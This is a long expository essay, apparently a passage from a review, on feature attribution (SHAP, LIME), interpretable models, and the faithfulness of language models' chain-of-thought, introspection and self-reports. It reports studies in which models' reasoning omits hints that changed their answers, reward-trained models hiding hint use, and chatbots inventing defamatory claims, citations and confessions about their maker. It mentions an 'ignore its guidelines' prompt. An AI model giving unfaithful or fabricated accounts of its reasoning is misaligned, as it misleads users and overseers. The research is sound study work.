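Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on this formula. They showed that only Shapley's amounts have all three of the following properties. The amounts add up exactly to the output. An input missing from a case gets no credit. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's credit doesn't fall.

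Most models can't run with an input missing, so a program also needs a way to work out v(S). SHAP uses the average output for people who match Lucie on the inputs in S. In the bank's records, the average is 15.5% for all 1,000 applicants, 32.5% for the 200 with late payments and 23.3% for the 300 with low incomes. SHAP therefore assigns ½(32.5 − 15.5) + ½(40 − 23.3), or 16.8 points, to late payments and 7.7 to low income. Together they add up to the 24.5-point difference between Lucie's output and the average.

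### Compared with whom?

Late payments got 20 points in one calculation and 16.8 in the other because the baseline changed. Other baselines make more of a difference:

| Baseline | Baseline's risk | Points to explain | Late payments | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 10% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Applicant with low income only | 15% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Applicant with late payments only | 25% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
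| Average applicant | 15.5% | 24.5 | 16.8 | 7.7 |

Every row is correct. If a colleague on the same low salary always pays on time and got a mortgage, late payments account for the whole difference between him and Lucie. If her brother pays as late as she does but earns more, income accounts for the whole difference between them. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) treats attributions as answers to contrastive questions about why the model gave one output rather than another.

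They also prove that the amounts from several popular methods are averages of one-to-one comparisons like these. If we compare Lucie with each of the 1,000 applicants in turn and average the credits, late payments get 17 points and low income gets 7.5. A common version of SHAP that ignores any connection between the inputs gives the same amounts.

None of these rows shows anyone's reason. Changing the baseline, a setting in the explanation software, can move all the attribution from late payments to income, but it wouldn't change any reason the designers had for treating people like Lucie as high risks. A bank that preferred not to discuss income could even choose the second row and truthfully state that income contributed nothing.

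### Inputs that go together

For Lucie, it makes little difference whether a method accounts for connections between inputs, but it matters a lot in an example from Merrick and Taly. A removal company's model recommends every man and no woman, however well they lift, and all the good lifters in its data happen to be men. A man who lifts well scores 1, and the average score is 0.9. SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to his being male and 0.05 to his lifting, because anyone who learns that an applicant lifts well can infer that he is a man. The version that ignores connections gives 0.10 to his being male and nothing to his lifting. Someone checking for discrimination with the original definition would wrongly conclude that the model uses lifting ability.

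*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original definition is useful because it can expose a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. But somebody has to decide which inputs to include, and that decision changes the result. Suppose the bank sends a reminder letter to everyone who pays late and lists the letters as a third input. The letters add no information, but SHAP would still split the credit for late payments between the payments and the letters, giving 8.4 points to each, while low income would get 7.6. Late payments, which looked more than twice as important as income before the letters were added, would now look about equally important.

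Ignoring the connections causes a different problem, because the program then has to run the model on people who don't exist, such as a late payer who received no letter. The data used to fit the model contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may be more or less arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, an older method that doesn't use Shapley's averaging. It alters a case in many small ways, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, LIME's approach gives late payments 20 points and low income 10, but the sum predicts 37.5% for Lucie instead of 40%, because it can't represent points that appear only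 when two problems occur together. If each change to Lucie's file halves how much a version counts, late payments get 21.7 points and low income 11.7.

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that attributions can reveal problems that test results miss. They examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones and got 94% of its test cases right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting", which nobody had wanted the program to use, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

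### From dependence to purpose

If Lucie sees the attribution "late payments: 20 points", she might conclude that the output depends on her late payments, that late payments cause people to default, or that somebody wanted late payments to count against her. The attribution supports only the first conclusion.

Anyone with access to the model can check whether its output depends on an input by changing the input and running the model again. But this dependence doesn't establish that the input causes borrowers to default. Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, mentions a medical program that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Its output did depend on asthma, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. The patients with asthma were already getting intensive care, and the data reflected its benefits. Similarly, an unreliable employer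 may cause both late payments and default. If so, automatic payments could improve Lucie's score without making her more likely to keep her house. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calls confusing attribution with causation a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

The claim about what somebody wanted is harder to rule out, since the designers chose to include late payments. But they let fitting to the records determine how much the payments would count, and in which direction. If late payers had defaulted less often than other people, the fitted model would have favoured them.

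### A health score trained on cost

A study of patients at American hospitals shows how far an output can depart from anything its designers wanted. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and training target of a commercial program that identifies patients with complex health needs. Health systems use scores from such programs to offer people extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these programs cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

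The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the extra help automatically. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

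The program used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, on average $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. All the patients had insurance, so to explain the spending gap the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

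To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients' data, again without race, and changed only the target. They held back a third of the data from training and measured the results on it.

| Training target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
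| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

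An attribution would not have revealed any of this. A method that changes inputs and reruns the model has to give race zero, since race isn't an input, yet the score treated equally ill patients differently by race. An auditor who added race to the list and used SHAP's original definition might find that race got some credit, but that wouldn't show that anyone had wanted it to count. Predicting cost was a deliberate choice, and it produced the racial gap. It was also the standard approach in the industry, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used it too. The study can't rule out private motives at the company, but they aren't needed to explain the gap.

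The opposite error is to conclude that a model depends on a feature because its explanation does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that ProPublica made this error when it investigated COMPAS, a program that scores offenders. ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simpler model could have used race in place of a complicated relationship between those factors and the score. ProPublica's finding about false alarms doesn't depend on this step, because it compares scores with what people later did. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

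### How well attributions match each other and the model

These methods agree with each other less than early users often hoped. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey, who report this result, add that Bilodeau and colleagues have since proved that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

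Recent evaluations have not resolved the disagreement between LIME and SHAP. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, still cites it as a reason to develop more reliable ways of evaluating both. In experiments with synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME, which depends on a random sample of altered cases. Stability is useful because Lucie shouldn't get a different explanation each time somebody runs the method, but a stable method can still give the same wrong explanation every time.

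The disagreement between the rows of Lucie's table is harmless because they use different baselines, and stating the baseline resolves it. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. That seems right for baselines. But if someone uses an attribution to predict what will happen when an input changes, a test can show whether the prediction is right.

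*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a test of this kind from October 2026. The researchers intervened on features inside a neural network, which are patterns that a second network picks out of the first one's activity. They then compared the measured effects with the rankings from SHAP and two other methods. In one part of the experiment, the three methods agreed with each other moderately to strongly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but all of them matched the measured effects poorly, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate.

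The same experiment found that an explanation can be faithful in one respect and not in another. Attributions computed for an individual case were better than averages over many cases at showing whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They were no better at showing how important the feature was, and in one part of the experiment they were worse. The results also varied with the sample, so a single draw of 20 features was too small to support a claim of faithfulness. The experiment tested internal features rather than entries on a loan form, so it is only indirect evidence about credit models. It does show that a bank has to validate its explanations by changing inputs and observing how the model responds, because agreement between two explanation methods isn't enough.

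### Explaining without opening the box

Esposito thinks that much of this research starts from the wrong idea of an explanation. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023) separates transparency, which means that people can follow how a system works, from explanation, which is a further communication. A colleague who is asked to explain a decision reformulates it, adding whatever the particular listener needs to make sense of it, without revealing any thoughts or neurons. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. Esposito argues that we should ask the same of machines, and that asking more is a double standard. On this view, an explanation can come from a different process than the output did without being defective.

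Cappelen and Dever argue at the end of their book that knowledge of the internal computation can't be necessary for giving reasons, since people explained and justified their actions for thousands of years while knowing nothing about their brains. They find it tempting to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant.

They also distinguish three kinds of reason, which helps to show what Lucie could be asking for. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, as reducing childhood obesity counts in favour of a tax on sugary drinks. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act. The legislators who passed the tax may have been motivated by their shares in bottled water companies. An explanatory reason accounts for why something happened. If John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason, but the explanatory reason is that John *knows* about the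 betrayal, since he wouldn't have thrown the punch otherwise.

An attribution can give Lucie only an explanatory reason, namely why the model gave 40%. The bank's motivating reason is that it wants to avoid losses. Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason, which must be normative. The bank might say that 40 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted and that lending at that default rate would be unwise. It can say this without looking inside the model, and she can argue with it. Cappelen and Dever add that this entitlement makes sense only if the system has said something that needs justifying. That condition seems unnecessary, because the bank refused her and would owe her a justification even if it had decided by tossing a coin.

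So an explanation doesn't need to reveal the machinery, but it does need to be true, as explanations between people do. If a loan officer tells Lucie that he refused her because of her late payments, she doesn't need to know about his neurons, but his explanation is false if he never looked at her payment record. Suppose the bank tells her that she hasn't been in her job long enough, when its model doesn't use job history. She understands the explanation, objects, and sends in her employment contract showing five years' service. The explanation succeeds by Esposito's test, but the model gives her 40% again because the contract changes none of its inputs.

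Esposito wants explanations to give people some control over automated decisions, and an invented reason gives Lucie none. *Transparency versus explanation* therefore goes too far in claiming that a user's understanding need not relate to the machine's processes, especially now that language models can write plausible reasons on request. An explanation can leave out nearly everything about the process, but what it includes has to match what the output depended on.

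### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that don't need a separate explanation. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. But "wrong" isn't quite the right word for an attribution, which doesn't try to reproduce the model. Lucie's 20 and 10 points, for example, answer a narrow question exactly.

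But they can easily mislead her. If low income accounts for 10 points of her 40%, she might expect a better-paid job to lower it to 30%, which the bank would still refuse. The job would actually lower it to 25%, and she would get the mortgage. The table of four groups shows this, but nobody could work it out from the two amounts, because the averaging has removed it.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful entries, such as income or the number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet according to Rudin a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest just as well. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data.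 Rudin concedes that deep networks have large advantages in tasks such as recognising images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, deployers should have to prove that no readable model is about as accurate before they use an unreadable one. According to the paper, such a rule would probably permit unreadable models rarely, if ever.

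Esposito replies that readable models don't solve the general problem, citing Scott Robbins. Robbins argues that if a decision needs an explanation, a person must be able to check that the system used acceptable considerations, but that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable doesn't need machine learning. The loan model shows why this doesn't follow. The bank could have known that income and payment history were acceptable considerations without knowing that together they were associated with a default rate of 40%. It needed the records to find that out, and it could still read the resulting table.

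Reading a model also has limits. If the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had been a table with four rows, anyone could have seen exactly how it depended on its inputs, but the table wouldn't have shown that "risk" meant cost.

### What Lucie needs in order to object

Lucie's position is a good test of these proposals because she wants to change the decision. To do that, she needs to see what the bank recorded about her, whatever the law obliges it to tell her. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and sometimes determine whether a defendant gets bail. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. If Lucie's late payments belong to another customer with the same name, correcting the record reduces her figure to 15%, and she can win her case without understanding the model.

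If the record is right, she needs to know which changes would alter the result. For her, either a higher income or a clean payment record would be enough. A list of credited points doesn't include this, but the bank can find it by running the model on an altered file, even if the model is as complicated as SmartCredit.

Lucie also needs to know what the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A judge who did know could allow for it. If Lucie knows that the bank's model doesn't use job history, she can point to her five years in the same job and ask a loan officer to consider them, and the bank's own records would support her. She should also ask what the designers trained the model to predict, since arguing that she is unlikely to default won't help her much if the model predicts what a loan will cost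 the bank.

Lucie might accept all of this, including the 40%, and still object that the bank shouldn't turn away 100 people when 60 of them would repay. No explanation of the model is relevant to that objection, because somebody at the bank chose the 30% threshold and only the bank can defend it.

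## Reading a system's own account of why it gave an output

Feature attribution takes software, access to the model and someone who can interpret the results. A language model seems to offer a shortcut, since anyone can type "why?" and get an answer in plain English. Suppose the bank replaces its four-row table with a language model that reads Lucie's file and writes "40%". When a loan officer asks why, the model writes that her low income and late payments together suggest a high risk. This self-explanation is easier to follow than "late payments: 20 points", but Lucie needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning it matches what produced the output.

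### A second run of the same process

The model writes its explanation the way it writes anything else. It starts from the text so far, which now includes Lucie's file, the figure of 40% and the loan officer's question. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats. No step looks up how the 40% came about.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output is not an explanation in the usual technical sense. Such an explanation has to reflect the process behind the output, for example by drawing on the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it runs). Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as explanations because they have a definite relation to how the model behaves. A self-explanation, by contrast, is only another output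 of the same kind as the first. If information about the first run isn't available during the second, the self-explanation can't reflect that run, even when it happens to be correct. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they seem to explain.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent court cases from ChatGPT. They had tried to verify one output with another by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and got the answer that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. Sarkar does see exoplanations as useful for making people think. A chatbot could output a statement that it can't explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its earlier answer.

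The argument depends on the "if". In the usual design, a language model computes each new word from both the earlier words and their activations, so some trace of how it processed Lucie's file could affect what it later writes about the file. Sarkar has shown only that a model isn't guaranteed access to the causes of its output, not that it has no access. The order of the text also matters, because a reason written after "40%" can't have produced that figure. But many newer models write out their reasoning first and then compute the answer partly from it. We therefore need experiments to find out whether self-explanations are faithful.

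### Planting a hint

The best-known experiments plant a cause that the researchers know about and then look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write such reasoning at length. All 12 were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. The procedure has four steps:

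1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The bank could run the same test on Lucie's file. Suppose the file contains a note from a branch manager guessing that her risk is 40%. If the model's estimate drops to 25% when somebody deletes the note, she lost the mortgage because of the note. An explanation that mentions only her income and payments is then unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

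Turpin and co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023, before today's reasoning models. They gave models misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed the answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

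Young used the same six categories of hint on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and the scoring method. The main scoring method used another language model as a judge, and the second searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges.

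| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

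The professor's row shows why the scoring method matters. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. If a model notes the opinion in its chain of thought, says it will solve the problem independently and then reaches the professor's answer, the keyword search will probably count the mention, but the judge will probably not find that the reasoning relied on the opinion.

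A faithfulness rate depends on the hints and the scoring rule as well as the model, so the higher rates don't show that models became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference is partly because the newer hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The third step also has a weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs, and different self-explanations, for the same prompt, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Young used settings meant to make the outputs repeatable, but asked each question only once without a hint. Some answers may have changed simply because the prompt did, and matched the hinted option by chance. In those cases, it would have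 been correct for the explanation to leave out the hint.

For somebody in Lucie's position, the most worrying result is the gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks this suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane possibility is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Either way, a bank that shows customers only the final answer may leave out the part that mentions the manager's note.

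Two papers offer some evidence about when to trust a chain of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. If that's right, a model that works out the total cost of Lucie's mortgage over 25 years probably depends on the steps it writes down. A model that outputs 40% from just two facts may not need to write anything, so its stated reasons deserve less trust.

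### Explanations that help people predict

Another way to test a self-explanation is to see whether it helps anyone predict the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this as a general test. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and guesses how the model will respond to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the guesses more accurate. The paper found that self-explanations do help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found an improvement, both for people and for language models acting as judges, though the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

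Lucie could use an explanation of this kind. If the model's explanation was that it would have accepted either problem alone, she could predict 15% for an applicant with only a low income and 25% for one with only late payments, and the bank could run both files through the model to check. An explanation that passes such checks gives people much of what they want from one, which counts against Sarkar's title, though perhaps not against the argument.

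A model's ability to predict its own behaviour doesn't show that it has looked inside itself. An experienced loan officer might have made the same predictions from knowing how lenders behave. To find out whether a model has what philosophers call privileged access, a source of knowledge about itself that outsiders lack, researchers have to compare it with an outsider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such comparisons. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from records of what it had done. The first model did better, which suggests that it was using information the records didn't contain. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better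 than they matched another model's.

### Looking for introspection

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may not show whether a system is introspecting, because a correct self-description can come from a good guess. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its description changed too. Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude models when a prompt mentioned a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

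An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise, so the injections weren't simply making the model more likely to say "yes". In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The successful answers contained details about how the thought felt, which the experiment couldn't confirm. When the prompt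 only asked whether anything unusual was happening, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the loan officer's question. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it. Normally the model then described the word as an accident. But when they also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended on its earlier internal states, which is the kind of access that Sarkar doubted. The account was still false, because the researchers had chosen the word. So a self-explanation can depend on a model's internal states and still get the cause of the output wrong.

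Later experiments have had mixed results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models could detect an injection that had ended before they were asked about it. Their responses carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, roughly enough to pick one out of three equally likely candidates. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts and, as its title indicates, distinguishes noticing that something has happened from knowing what it was. Training helps a great deal. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and it correctly named concepts that weren't in its training 71.2% of the time.

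These results raise a persistent worry that an injection might produce a correct report without involving the state the report describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reduces this worry by changing a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same. It also identifies internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and where the model locates it.

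Smaller models do worse. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that their apparent ability to detect injections came entirely from a general tendency to answer "yes", an explanation Lindsey had ruled out for Claude. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), one model gave the same answer to "did anything change?" in every trial that could be scored, so its answers could not distinguish real interventions from sham ones. Yet it stated lower confidence when the intervention was real. Given a random pair of one real and one sham trial, its confidence figures would correctly identify the real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But apart from one excess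 of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, although the model could learn to name the state perfectly.

So a model's report of an internal state is weak evidence for that state unless somebody has tested that kind of report in that model, and the lack of a report is poor evidence that the state is absent. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable of the Claude models tested, and newer ones may do better. But even a model that detected every injected concept might not be able to explain correctly why it had given Lucie 40%. It could detect that late payments were represented in its internal state and still fail to identify that the figure would fall to 15% without them.

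### Where a stock phrase comes from

Researchers can trace the history of some of the statements chatbots output about themselves. When asked whether they are conscious, many chatbots have replied with some version of "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the source of this wording in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose makers have published the models' training texts and intermediate versions.

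Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of ordinary text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller collection of example dialogues between a user and an assistant. For OLMo 2, they then adjust the model using pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Šekrst counted how many times "as an AI language model" occurs per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at each stage.

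| Training text | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text for Pythia | 0 |
| Pretraining text similar to OLMo 2's | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for OLMo 2 | 2,664 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers for OLMo 2 | 4,907 |

After four trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Fine-tuning on only 0.65 billion tokens raised that to 25%. Šekrst had instead expected the model to pick up the phrase from the web, where people often quote chatbots.

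When the finished OLMo model was asked plainly whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 replies were denials. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 replies were claims to be conscious. When it was asked for a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong. When Šekrst removed the hidden formatting that marks the assistant's turn in a conversation, the share of replies in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

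Šekrst proposes two conditions for a self-report to count as evidence of the state it describes. The reference condition requires the report to be about the system that produced it, so that "I" refers to that system and not to a character in a story. The causation condition requires the state to help produce the report. If a friend tells you that it's raining, the rain is part of why she said so. A recording of the same words from last year isn't evidence of today's weather, because today's weather had no part in producing it. Šekrst concludes that none of the models in the study met both conditions, and that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

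These models were very small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the largest chatbots. Tracing where a phrase came from also doesn't prove that no inner state lies behind it. Šekrst accepts that people learn to talk about their feelings from other people, but in their case we have independent evidence that what they report depends on how they feel. Lindsey's injections provide such evidence for a few reports by a few models, but not for the denial of consciousness.

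A stock phrase may still reveal something about the people who made the system. At the rate in the table, the phrase occurs about 1,700 times in OLMo 2's example dialogues. Šekrst holds that every sentence in such a collection reflects a decision. That seems slightly too strong, since people can adopt a large collection without approving every line, but the repetition is good evidence that somebody chose dialogues in which the assistant talks like this. If Lucie's bank fine-tuned its model to write "I assess every applicant on their individual merits", we could learn from the sentence what the bank wanted customers to read, but not how the model arrived at 40%.

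### A chatbot's account of its maker

In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware, in a case that tests how far people can rely on a system's account of itself. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products produced about him that year, including invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record he doesn't have and a claim that he was at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The chatbots cited nonexistent news articles for many of these statements. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true.

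Since Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove actual malice, which in American law means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that knowledge or been that reckless. Starbuck cites the chatbot's own output as support. According to the complaint, Google's Gemini produced a response on 9 September 2025 attributing the problem not to hallucination but to "a deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation of individuals" with whom Google's executives disagree politically. The response also included the claim that Gemini had delivered false information about him to about 2,843,917 users. A later response described Google's motive as silencing a critic.

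The complaint doesn't quote the question that led to these answers. It mentions only "a user prompt" and says elsewhere that Gemini gave the answer about bias "when probed". The wording could matter a great deal, because one instruction turned most of the OLMo model's denials into assertions. Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025) quotes Google's public response that hallucinations are a known problem and that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

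*Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the chatbot's supposed admissions red herrings. It argues that a chatbot's statements about the facts and the law aren't evidence of either, and that actual malice concerns what the company knew.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) nevertheless refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the case, and she let Gemini's account count in Starbuck's favour for the time being. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the complaint's factual claims and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, so the ruling doesn't find that the account is true, or even likely. Adams wrote that she would not rule out that Google's AI can review and understand its own design, that it therefore knows it was built to defame people like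 Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational and left the question of how the answer came about to discovery, in which both sides have to produce evidence. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, a question that courts take up in other cases.

The account could support Starbuck's case only if we could infer how Gemini works from what it wrote, and separately infer what somebody at Google intended from how it works.

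Under Šekrst's conditions, we could infer something about Gemini's workings from its statement only if the statement is about the system that produced it and depends on the bias it describes, so that Gemini would have answered differently without that bias. Investigators could test this by giving Gemini the same prompts about people it describes accurately, or about an invented poet whom no executive could dislike. These prompts would serve as controls, like Lindsey's trials without an injection. If Gemini produced the same confession in response, its confession about Starbuck would be worthless as evidence of how it works.

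There is already reason to doubt Gemini's account. The introspection experiments concern patterns that are active while a model runs, and an executive's motive isn't one of those. Gemini could only have got that from its training text, its instructions or a document it had access to. A model's weights don't keep a count of its users either, so the figure of 2,843,917 would have to come from records that Google had connected to the chatbot. That figure could be checked against Google's own logs. The complaint also gives an example of a chatbot misreporting its maker's conduct. Starbuck says that in 2023 Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, stated that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him, when Google had done neither.

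Researchers could test Gemini for bias without asking it whether it is biased, by putting identical questions to it about a few hundred activists of different political views and counting the invented accusations. The complaint includes one comparison of this sort, in which Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to write them about "AOC", the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That is a single pair of requests to an older system, about two people of very different fame, and it concerns what Bard refused to write rather than what it made up.

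Even if such a test found that Gemini invents more accusations against conservatives, somebody would still have to show that Google wanted this, because it could be a side effect of training, like the racial gap in the hospital program's scores. Similarly, suppose a chatbot on the bank's website told Lucie that the bank had built its model to reject people on low incomes. The chatbot would be partly right about the model, since all 100 of the past applicants the model would have refused had low incomes. But the model would have accepted the other 200 low-income applicants, and the pattern came from fitting the model to repayment records.

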